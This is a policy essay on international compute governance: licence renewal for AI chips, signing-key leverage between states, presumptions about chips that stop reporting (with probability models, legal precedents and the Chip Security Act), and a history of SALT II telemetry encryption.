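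Renewing licences locally is the best way to deal with a cut cable. Petrie suggests using satellite links or carrying storage devices to the site by hand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way for governments to pause AI development, also allows licences on physical media, so that the system can work in data centres with no outside connection. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes. If that is the figure for one chip, 10,000 chips would need 100 megabytes, which a courier could carry on a memory stick.

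The courier would also have to bring out the chips' stored reports, because the authority should not renew a licence without them. Distance need not be a serious obstacle, since the draft by Scher and colleagues suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. If licences last two days or more, a single cut cable should rarely shut down a compliant data centre.

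Couriers would help less if an attacker disabled many sites at once, and would not help at all if the authority could not sign. Some operators may also resist sending anything out of an isolated data centre. Petrie and Aarne propose data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction, to bring licences in without letting secrets out. But nonces have to leave the data centre in Petrie's security-block design, and reports have to leave it under any version of this rule.

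### Holding other states' chips hostage

A party that signs licences could withhold them as leverage. In the basic flexHEG arrangement, every approver must sign a new firmware version. Aarne and Petrie warn that one approver could refuse, let the old version approach its expiry date and demand concessions from the rest. The danger would be greatest if that approver had secretly learned to bypass the lock on its own chips, because it could then disable everyone else's while its own kept running.

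The main proposed remedy is to let a majority of approvers extend the life of the existing rules, while still requiring every approver to agree to any change. That way, one state could not stop the whole system. A majority can still abuse its power, for example if two of three approvers threaten the third.

Letting a single approver grant an extension would remove that threat but create another. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that publicly agrees to stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for some of its own data centres. Chips could reveal the deception by attesting to their firmware version, but the state might claim that any chips not reporting had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers or dates every signature, which might prevent conflicting extensions, but they leave the details to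 future research.

For operating licences, they propose that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all those states refused. This protects states well against coercion, but a state whose chips had stopped reporting could renew its own licences if it held one of the keys. Requiring more signatures would make this harder, but it would also make it easier for other states to stop that state's chips.

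| States with keys | Signatures needed | Who can stop a state's chips | How a state with a key can keep its own silent chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Both together | It signs alone |
| 2 | 2 | Either one | It needs the other's consent |
| 3 | 1 | All three together | It signs alone |
| 3 | 2 | Any two | It needs one ally |
| 3 | 3 | Any one | It needs both others' consent |

If the United States and China run the treaty alone, either each country can stop the other's chips or each can exempt itself. The middle option, extension by majority, needs at least one more signer that both countries trust. Aarne and Petrie mention that smaller states could act together as one approver. Such a group might fill that role, but both superpowers would find it hard to let it decide whether their data centres run.

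A signer may also fail to respond for innocent reasons. Ansari lists this among the open questions for systems where several parties must approve a training run. A treaty would need to say how long the other parties must wait and whether they may continue without the missing signature.

Some people might welcome a veto. Aarne and Petrie note that it would let AI development continue only if all the major powers consented, which could be justified if the technology threatened everyone. They find a veto more workable when it applies only to research and development chips. With a good baseline mode, a state that lost its licences could still run hospitals and businesses. Aarne and Petrie still doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier development indefinitely.

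### Proving that a silent chip is off

When a licence expires, the monitoring body knows that it has not renewed the licence, but it does not know whether the chip has stopped, because a chip that cannot report also cannot confirm that it has shut down. The chip might still be running because the state has stolen a signing key, tampered with the clock or found a way around the licence check.

The first flexHEG report suggests that states could prove to each other that nobody had issued a licence for a particular device. Other states would then know that the device was not operating, even if they could not inspect it. A signature is enough to prove that a licence exists, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving that none exists would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key. The proof would also assume that the lock on the chip had worked.

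Physical checks do not depend on the lock. Scher and Thiergart suggest measuring a data centre's power draw to verify that the whole site is unplugged, accounting for any backup generators and possibly using thermal imaging. If only some chips are off, cameras or inspectors could check them. A complete shutdown of 10,000 chips, which together normally draw about 10 megawatts, should be fairly easy to confirm from outside.

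A baseline mode that keeps hospital services running would remove the simplest evidence that the restriction had taken effect, a drop in electricity use. A data centre running approved models still uses a lot of electricity, and power readings cannot reliably distinguish that work from forbidden training. Inspectors would need to examine the chips or their network connections, or house the chips running in baseline mode in a separate building.

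Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires continued checks after power-off, because a chip that should have stopped may still be running. Similarly, Article V counts broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction. This caution seems right, because an undetected failure of the lock would be worse than a failure of monitoring alone. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that bypassed the restrictions could gain a large advantage over rivals whose chips were still restricted.

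### The dispute over alleged kill switches

Governments have already argued about whether foreign chips contain a remote off-switch. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, which the company had designed to comply with US export limits. About two weeks earlier, the US government had allowed NVIDIA to resume selling the chip in China (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). The regulator said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It also pointed to US lawmakers' calls for location tracking, which Export Compliance Daily took as a reference to the Chip Security Act (*China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips*, 2025).

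NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. A few days later it published the statement against kill switches, which MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributed to the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr. NVIDIA said in the statement that such controls should never exist, and called a hardwired kill switch a permanent flaw that attackers could exploit. It compared the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers later found serious flaws in the device.

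Supporters of the Chip Security Act also distanced themselves from remote shutdown. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause stating that the law does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." But according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which criticised the bill, the Act would also direct the Commerce Department to assess whether further mechanisms were needed, including ones that slow chips down or disable them.

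None of this shows that the H20 had a kill switch. The regulator's published statement offered no technical evidence, and NVIDIA and China both had commercial and political reasons for what they said. NVIDIA wanted to keep its Chinese customers, and China was trying to develop its own chips. The dispute concerned a hidden control that a foreign company might operate under a rival government's laws. A treaty mechanism would bind both sides, and it would avoid the complaint about secrecy because it would be declared in advance and open to inspection.

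Any licence that needed a foreign signature would draw the complaint that a foreign power could switch off Chinese computers. American politicians would presumably object just as strongly to a licence that needed a Chinese signature. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative for this reason, calling it "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would reject. He adds that proposals to share the authority among several countries exist only in outline.

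Despite its suspicions of NVIDIA's chips, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200 in January 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. A government that needs computing power may accept some risk of interference by a foreign supplier. But letting three companies buy chips is a much smaller risk than making every large data centre in the country depend on a rival's signature every few days.

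## Treating silence as a violation

If a treaty presumes a violation when chips stop reporting, the chips keep running, so no foreign government can halt a country's data centres by withholding a signature. The state must instead account for the missing reports, and what it has to explain depends on which of three main presumptions the treaty makes.

### Three versions of the presumption

The mildest way to treat silence as a violation is to call it a reporting breach, the procedural violation that Baker and colleagues describe. The monitoring body only has to show that a report was due and did not arrive. The state can reply that the monitoring body's own servers were at fault or that the treaty excuses the failure, and it does not have to explain what the chips were doing.

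The substantive form of the rule is a rebuttable presumption of violation, which the state must overcome by showing that its silent chips did no forbidden work. Showing that a switch broke would not be enough, because chips behind a broken switch can still train a model.

Under a conclusive presumption, silence counts as proof of forbidden use, and no later evidence can change the finding. The state would be in violation even if protected counters on every chip showed that the whole site had been idle.

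| Version | What the state can show in reply | An honest state with a cut cable |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting breach | The monitoring body caused the gap, or the treaty excuses it | Has an excuse, or commits a minor breach |
| Rebuttable presumption | The chips did no forbidden work | Clears itself if good enough records survive |
| Conclusive presumption | Only that no report was missing | Counts as having done forbidden work |

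A treaty can fairly treat silence as a breach of the duty to report, because it then finds only that the reports stopped. The state also controls most of what keeps the reports coming, since it can lay a second cable, stock spare parts and renew certificates on time. A conclusive presumption that the silence hid some other violation is harder to justify, because that violation may never have happened and an honest state could not rebut the finding. The presumption would be defensible only if chips in compliant use almost never stopped reporting, and in a large fleet some fail every day.

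British drink-driving law contains a close parallel. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver who fails to provide a breath, blood or urine specimen "without reasonable excuse" commits an offence, and the court does not have to decide whether the driver was drunk. The maximum penalties for someone who was driving are about the same as for drink-driving itself, so a drunk driver gains little by refusing. A treaty could copy both the exception for reasonable excuses and the matching penalty. The parallel is weaker for a government training a forbidden model, which might gain more from the model than it would lose from any penalty.

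The drafters would also have to decide what the state promises. If it promises that reports will arrive, a private operator's carelessness puts the state in breach even if no official knew. If it promises only to take reasonable steps, the monitoring body would have to argue about maintenance schedules and staffing in a building it may never enter. A promise that reports will arrive, with a short list of excuses, would be much easier to apply.

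### When silence gives the worst away

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which sellers know more about a product than buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a seller who can prove a product's quality at no cost. The seller cannot lie convincingly but can stay silent. Both concluded that buyers should assume the worst about a silent seller's product.

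For example, suppose five data centres, ranked from A (the most compliant) to E (the least), can each prove how well they have complied. If all five stay silent, outsiders judge each of them as average. A is better than average, so it publishes its proof, and outsiders then think less of the other four. B is now better off publishing too, and C and D follow in turn for the same reason. Only E stays silent, so everyone knows that it complied least.

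If treaty reporting worked like this, even a conclusive presumption of violation would not harm any honest state. But that requires that every site can always prove its record, that outsiders know it can, and that proving it is no burden. The first condition fails when chips lose their network links.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) models a company whose manager sometimes has no information to disclose and cannot prove having none. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager is uninformed or hiding bad news, so they lower their opinion of the company without assuming the worst. Some managers with bad news therefore do better by staying silent.

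A simple case shows how much cover this gives. Let compliance scores be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let a share u of sites have no proof, regardless of their score. Sites with proof publish if they score above a cutoff t. A site exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way, so t must equal the average score of the silent sites. These are the sites without proof, which average ½, and the sites with proof but scores below t, which average t/2. Therefore

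t = [u × ½ + (1 − u) × t × t/2] ÷ [u + (1 − u) × t],

which simplifies to t = √u ÷ (1 + √u).

If 1% of sites have no proof, the cutoff is about 0.09, so the worst 9% of sites with proof can withhold it and pass as sites that have none. Making breakdowns a hundred times rarer lowers the cutoff only to about 0.01. Better equipment therefore helps, but even a few genuine breakdowns allow a larger number of sites to hide bad results.

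Providing proof can also harm the party that provides it. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that people in this position may keep quiet even when their news is moderately good. In the example above, if no equipment ever broke but publishing did a site harm worth 0.05 on the same scale, every site scoring below 0.10 would stay silent. For a military data centre, the harm might be exposing secret work that the treaty allows. This matters most under a rebuttable presumption, because a compliant government might accept a finding against it rather than open its records.

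### The probability that a silent chip hides a violation

A treaty usually needs a simpler distinction than a compliance score, between chips used for forbidden work and chips that are not. Let q be the share of chips used in violations, and assume that these chips always stay silent. Let p be the probability that an honest chip is silent when a report is due. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent chip is being used in a violation is

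P(violation | silence) = q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × p).

If 0.1% of a million chips are violating the treaty (q = 0.001) and 1% of compliant chips are silent (p = 0.01), the silent chips include all 1,000 violating chips and about 9,990 of the 999,000 compliant ones. Only about 9% of the silent chips are therefore violating. A conclusive presumption that silence is a violation would wrongly count about ten compliant chips as violating for each one that is. If p falls to 0.0001, only about 100 compliant chips are silent, and the share of silent chips that are violating rises to about 91%.

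| Share of chips in violation (q) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

When violations are rare, a silence is more likely than not to hide a violation only if q is larger than p. The monitoring body can estimate p from its own records after a few years. It has no comparable way to measure q, and rival governments would disagree about q most when trust between them was lowest. A government that already suspected its rival could treat a silence as near-proof of a violation, even if a neutral judge thought it was probably a fault.

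Even p is uncertain. If q is 0.001, the earlier estimate of 410 silent chips per million gives a probability of 71%, while the Delta supercomputer's 99.5% availability, applied to honest chips, gives 17%.

The assumption that violators always stay silent also favors the presumption of violation. If they were silent only half the time, because they forged some reports or did their forbidden work between reports, the 9% in the main example would fall to about 5%.

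The formula covers one chip at one moment, and extending it to several chips by assuming their silences are independent can cause a more serious error. With p = 0.01, one silence multiplies the odds of a violation by 100, which raises the probability to 9%. Two independent silences, from chips that are either both compliant or both in violation, would multiply the odds by 10,000 and raise the probability to 91%. Three would raise it to 99.9%. But if one faulty power supply crashed a server and silenced all three chips, the second and third silences add almost no evidence, and an investigator who treated them as independent could become nearly certain of a violation because of a single fault.

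Independent reporting routes can also help the honest state. If a site has two routes that each fail 1% of the time, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together 0.01% of the time. That lowers p from 0.01 to 0.0001 and makes complete silence strong evidence of a violation. A treaty that presumes violations could therefore require backup routes first. Two cables in the same trench would not count, nor would two routes that end at the same checking service.

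Suppose the monitoring body responds to the silence in the 9% case by asking to inspect the site. If an honest state would refuse one time in ten, perhaps to protect secrets, and a violator nine times in ten, a refusal raises the probability of a violation to about 47%. These refusal rates are invented, but they show why a rebuttable presumption is more informative than a conclusive one. It gives an honest state a reason to produce evidence, and the monitoring body learns from the state's response.

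### What courts infer from missing evidence

Judges were drawing such inferences long before economists modelled them. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewelled ring and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. Nobody could tell the jury what the stones were worth, so the judge told the jurors to assume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. The goldsmith could have ended the uncertainty by doing so, and Grossman's and Milgrom's argument depends on the silent party having that ability.

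Courts have been more careful when evidence may have disappeared by accident. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in 2015, covers electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit. If the party lost them by failing to take reasonable steps to keep them, and nothing can replace them, a court may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. The drafters reasoned that a careless party may lose favourable records as well as unfavourable ones.

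A treaty that copied Rule 37(e) would protect careless but honest operators, but it would also require the monitoring body to prove intent, which is very hard when the state controls the building, the staff and the logs. The rule works partly because an American court can order people to testify and hand over their emails. An international monitoring body would have much weaker powers.

The International Court of Justice addressed the problem of control in the *Corfu Channel* case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines or that Albania knew about them. The court held in 1949 that a state's control of its territory does not by itself make it responsible for what happens there or shift the burden of proof. But because such control often prevents the injured state from getting direct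 proof, the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the evidence left "no room for reasonable doubt".

The evidence in that case was strong. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and court-appointed naval experts concluded that its lookouts should have noticed anyone laying mines. The court found Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, because it must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody.

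A silent data centre is under another state's exclusive control, so by the reasoning in *Corfu Channel*, the monitoring state could use the silence as evidence of forbidden use, together with power readings, intelligence reports and the timing of the gap. The silence alone would not prove forbidden use. If the parties want silence to shift the burden of proof, they have to write that into the treaty.

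When Britain refused to hand over certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, the court declined to draw a conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events themselves showed. The court also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the strait for mines in November 1946 without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. A state that suspects a silent data centre therefore cannot just send its own people in, and the treaty must also provide the right to inspect.

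Trade law gives judges more freedom to draw conclusions from a refusal. In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization held that a panel may draw adverse inferences when a government withholds information the panel has requested. Canada had refused to provide financing details for regional jets, but the Appellate Body left in place the panel's decision not to draw an inference. The power was optional, and it concerned a deliberate refusal, whereas a chip may stop reporting without any decision by its government.

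### Force majeure as an excuse

International law excuses some failures that a state could not prevent. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the defence of force majeure in Article 23 of its 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The state must show that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible to perform its obligation. It cannot use the defence if its own conduct caused the situation or it had accepted the risk.

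In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France in 1990, the tribunal held that force majeure requires absolute and material impossibility, and that greater difficulty or expense is not enough. A tornado that destroyed every link to a data centre would probably qualify for as long as the state had no other way to report. An expired certificate would not, because its expiry date was known in advance. A single broken cable would be harder to classify. The break may have been unforeseen, but the state could argue impossibility only if it had no satellite link or courier available, and the other side would ask why it had no backup.

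Under Article 27, the defence also ends when the obstacle does. The state must then resume performance, and it may still owe compensation. For chips, resuming performance would mean restoring the reports promptly. If the treaty covered stored records, the state would also have to hand over those from the gap.

Force majeure is a much better defense to a reporting breach than to a rebuttable presumption that the chips were misused. A tornado can explain why no reports arrived, but the chips may have kept running on backup power. A treaty should therefore keep the two issues separate, so that a state with a complete excuse for the silence may still have to show what its chips did. The same applies if a malicious outsider cut the cable, because the state could have taken advantage of the cut even though it was not to blame.

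### Unanswered location checks in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the American anti-smuggling bill, comes closer than most proposals to specifying what happens when a chip fails a check. The check covers the chip's location, not what it computes. Under one permitted method, trusted servers send the chip a signal and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Routing delays take up part of that time, so the chip is actually closer. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best.

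If no reply comes, the check reveals nothing about the chip's location. The chip could be in Shenzhen, or in the right data centre behind a badly configured firewall.

The bill's original text, published by the House Select Committee on China, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place. An unanswered check might not have met that standard. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, required a report whenever a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted. The rule would still have to allow reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

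A later version of the bill would let the Commerce Department leave out the reporting requirement. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add the bill to the annual defence bill. Its text says that the final rule "may include" the requirement, where the committee's version said that it "includes" one.

None of these versions presumes that a silent chip is in China. Under the text Huizenga offered, breaking the bill's rules violates export law, so a company could be punished for not reporting a failed check if the final rule required a report. The failed check itself would only be grounds for a report. This is milder than even the reporting breach described above, in which a chip's missing report puts the state in breach. The bill also does not apply to chips inside the United States, whereas a treaty would have to cover American data centres too.

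CSET's 2026 report on tracking AI chips takes a similar view. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote it, says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that location checks produce leads by flagging chips outside their intended locations, and that physical inspections are a useful supplement, especially for follow-on enforcement. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal-based checks. Under this approach, investigators would treat an unanswered check as a lead at most.

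Smuggling and treaty violations also differ in how common they are. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If, for illustration, 5% of the chips under an export rule had been diverted and never answered, and 1% of the others also failed to answer, 84% of unanswered checks would come from diverted chips. The treaty example above gave 9% with the same 1% fault rate. Silence that strongly suggests smuggling under an export rule therefore may not strongly suggest a violation under a treaty whose members mostly comply.

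Someone has to investigate the chips that stop reporting. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls within the Commerce Department, as having extremely constrained resources. If a million exported chips were subject to checks and half a percent failed to answer at any moment, the bureau would have 5,000 open cases, most of them possibly caused by network faults. Allowing time for repair before a report is due would remove many of these cases.

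As of 4 December 2026, the House committee had approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, but it was not yet law. Newsroom America reported in November that it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip bills, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill and that the text could appear within days. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, but the final wording could change the reporting duty again.

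Representative Foster, the bill's cosponsor, wants a stricter law. According to Newsroom America, he plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. An unverified chip would be restricted, as under fail-closed shutdown, without anyone having to interpret its silence.

### What the 2025 draft treaty presumes

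Article V(7) of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much firmer presumption. It counts broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until officials certify their destruction. A state may not destroy chips without oversight or salvage parts from them without permission.

The draft counts broken chips toward its limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster. A laboratory with 20 H100s, of which only 15 work, therefore has to keep all 20 in a declared, monitored facility. It cannot escape monitoring by reporting a few breakdowns, and a state cannot build a hidden reserve of chips that it has written off as dead.

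This presumption is close to conclusive, because a technician's report that the chip is dead does not overturn it. It is still reasonable, because an honest owner normally has the broken chip and can hand it over for destruction. The presumption also concerns only what the chip could do, so counting a dead chip as functional keeps it on the register without accusing anyone of training a forbidden model with it. A chip lost in a fire that left nothing to examine would be a harder case. The draft leaves the details of certification to an annex, which would need to cover such losses.

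Article II of the draft also presumes that AI development aims to create artificial superintelligence if it breaks the draft's training limits without the technical body's authorisation. A state therefore cannot defend an illegal training run by claiming a harmless purpose. But someone must first show that the run took place, and a missing report does not show that.

Article X would allow an inspection to investigate the silence. Once the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the state must grant access within 24 hours, and officials from another party may meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. But the inspection requires the council's consensus and "credible information about dangerous AI activities", and the draft does not say whether a silence counts as such information. If the silent site were in the United States or China, that country could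 also block the inspection with its own vote. A rebuttable presumption would work better with an automatic right to inspect after a set period of silence, since the state would otherwise control access to much of the evidence needed to test its explanation.

Article X also forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by national technical means. The draft defines those means to include satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. A blackout would be deliberate concealment in the ordinary sense, but a different article covers reports from the chips, so the ban might not apply. Even if it did, the accusing state would have to show that the silence was deliberate. The phrase comes from earlier arms control treaties, including SALT II, which applied it to encrypted missile telemetry that impeded verification.

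## Encrypted missile telemetry under SALT II and what replaced the rule

In the 1970s the United States checked Soviet missiles partly by intercepting their telemetry, the performance measurements a missile radios to engineers on the ground during a test flight. When the Soviet Union encrypted more of its telemetry, the two governments had to settle how much such data a state may hide from a rival that uses it to verify a treaty. They tried one rule in SALT II, the 1979 treaty from the second round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and replaced it in START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991.

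### What telemetry revealed

Satellites could count missile silos, but several SALT II limits concerned properties that photographs do not show. One was throw-weight, which the treaty text (1979) defines as the combined weight of a missile's reentry vehicles (the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere), the mechanism that releases and aims them, and any devices for getting past missile defences.

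SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), a change of up to 5 percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight counted as modernising an existing missile, and a larger change made it a new type. The Soviet Union did not disclose these figures, so the United States had to work them out by watching test flights and intercepting telemetry.

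In a simplified example, the upper stage of a missile burns 100 kilograms of fuel a second at constant thrust, and its acceleration doubles from 20 to 40 metres per second squared in 30 seconds. Because the thrust is constant, the mass must have halved. The stage burned 3,000 kilograms in that time, so its mass fell from 6,000 to 3,000 kilograms. Subtracting the weight of the empty stage leaves the throw-weight. Without the fuel-flow reading, an analyst would know only that the mass had halved, which would be equally true of a missile twice as heavy.

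American officials worried about this reading. In *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979), one official said that if encryption hid the fuel flow, the missile's range, throw-weight and launch-weight would be hard to determine. The official said an ICBM test used about 50 telemetry channels. Other reports from the time give figures from 31 to more than 1,000, probably because some counted radio channels and others counted individual measurements. The Soviet Union used a one-time code that was almost impossible to break, so the Americans could not tell which measurements an encrypted channel carried.

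Telemetry also contained information about things SALT II did not limit, such as the missile's accuracy, which any military would want to keep secret. Soviet negotiators said they should be free to encrypt that information, and this was a reasonable request.

### From the SS-18 tests to Article XV

For several years, American negotiators had to bargain over telemetry without mentioning it. The Washington Post reported that their government considered its interception methods too secret to discuss, so they pressed for a ban on "deliberate concealment measures" until a Soviet negotiator brought up telemetry. The Soviet Union had been encoding some channels since the mid-1970s. Robinson reported that it stopped doing so after the United States complained under SALT I, the 1972 agreements.

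On 12 July 1978, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko that limits on new missile types were among the most important issues left to settle. On 29 July the Soviet Union tested an SS-18, its largest modern missile, and encoded much of the telemetry. It did the same on 21 December and in April 1979. Kaiser (1979), in *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*, reported that all three tests involved a version with a single large warhead, and that the Soviets encoded everything the reentry vehicle transmitted. One of Kaiser's sources said the Soviets had been having trouble with this warhead, which would be a reason for secrecy unrelated to SALT.

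*U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (Burt, 1979) reports that American negotiators spent the autumn of 1978 trying to get such encoding banned, but the Soviet side refused. In October Vance told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that he was disappointed by "backward movement" on the issue, as he reported in a *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the White House*.

Vance and Gromyko reached the compromise when they met in December 1978. In his *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978), sent on 22 December, Vance wrote that he understood Gromyko to have accepted the day before a shared principle that banned any denial of telemetry that impedes verification. Gromyko stressed that the Soviet wording created a real obligation. Disputes about it could go to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body the two countries had set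 up to discuss treaty compliance. But Gromyko had not yet withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification.

Vance wanted agreement on a concrete case as well as a principle. On 23 December he told Gromyko that the encoding in the 29 July test would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko "did not contradict" him, according to Vance's *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978), and said he would recommend the modified language to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body. Much of this exchange was in private, without interpreters. The American claim that Moscow had agreed about the July test therefore rested on weak evidence, since Gromyko had only failed to object.

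The 21 December test took place while the two men were meeting. In January 1979 the United States warned Moscow that such encoding would violate the new treaty, citing the test as an example. Burt reported at the end of the month that Moscow had not replied. By May, American officials were telling Kaiser that the Soviets had accepted the American position in April, and that the treaty would prohibit encoding telemetry relating to a new or modified missile. They said the April test came before this agreement.

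President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Article XV bans "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". An attached statement, the Second Common Understanding, applies this ban to missile tests. Each side may transmit telemetry however it likes, including in encrypted form, but may not deliberately deny it to the other side "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance" with the treaty.

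Accounts differ on whether the United States asked for a complete ban on telemetry encryption. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Edward Rowny, the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, recalled the American position as "No encryption, period." The Washington Post reported that the United States did not propose a complete ban, mainly because its negotiators argued that the Soviets would never accept one.

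### Deciding when encryption impedes verification

To prove a violation, the United States had to show that the Soviet Union had withheld data on purpose and that the missing data made it harder to check a treaty limit. Encrypting telemetry is a deliberate act, so the argument was almost entirely about the second point. American negotiators admitted in 1979 that judging the second point was a "judgment call", and the Reagan administration still said so in 1986.

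Whether encryption impeded verification depended on what else the United States could find out. If a radar or satellite could measure a missile's throw-weight well enough, encrypting the fuel-flow data would not impede verification. But the United States kept its capabilities secret, so the Soviet Union could not know exactly how much encryption the treaty allowed. The permitted amount could also change without any change in Soviet behaviour. Early in 1979 the United States lost its monitoring stations in Iran. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, credited them with a 24-hour watch on Soviet missile tests. An encrypted channel that had hardly affected verification while the stations were working might have become a serious obstacle once they were gone.

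Complaining about encryption could also reveal what American intelligence was able to read. *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* (Gertz, 1985) described a secret American report on an exchange in the Standing Consultative Commission. When the American side objected to encryption, the Soviet side asked it to specify what information it could not pick up. The United States refused, because an answer would have shown the Soviet Union the limits of American electronic surveillance. The question may have been an attempt at espionage, but a government that wanted to encrypt only what the treaty allowed would also have needed to ask it.

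It was also difficult to tell which missile was being tested. Carter administration officials said that encoding telemetry from a familiar SS-18 did not matter, since the treaty's limits on missile characteristics applied to new and modified missiles. They told Kaiser that listening devices and satellites could recognise a test of an old missile even if some of its telemetry was in code. A Senate aide critical of SALT II asked how anyone could be sure of that when some of the identifying data were in the coded part. The officials may have been right about the SS-18, which they had watched many times, but the aide's objection is stronger for a modified missile designed to look like an old one.

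Rowny had a different complaint, which he called a "Catch 22". He said the Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, but then kept the things the Americans wanted to monitor out of those provisions. He concluded that the promise was meaningless. That goes too far, because the final treaty did limit throw-weight and new missile types, and telemetry was important for checking both. But he was right that the encryption rule applied only to data connected to another limit in the treaty.

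American officials disagreed about how much telemetry they needed. According to Burt, some accused Stansfield Turner, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, of exaggerating telemetry's importance and so hurting the chances of a treaty.

The commission could discuss such questions but had no neutral member to decide them. Its American and Soviet components answered to their own governments, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, defended this secrecy at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), saying it had made the discussions more candid and effective. Under SALT II the commission would also consider cases in which one side had unintentionally impeded verification, so the parties could raise an accident without first calling it a violation. But in a dispute over deliberate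 encryption, each government still decided for itself whether the treaty had been broken.

### The dispute over the SS-25

The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments said they would not undercut it as long as the other side did the same. Around 1981 the Soviet Union reportedly began to encrypt much more of its telemetry, and the United States protested more strongly.

Two new missiles made the issue urgent. In 1982 the Soviets began testing the SS-24 and declared it the one new type the treaty allowed them. Early in 1983 they began testing the SS-25, which they described as a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, although the treaty allowed a difference of only 5 percent. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that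 the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

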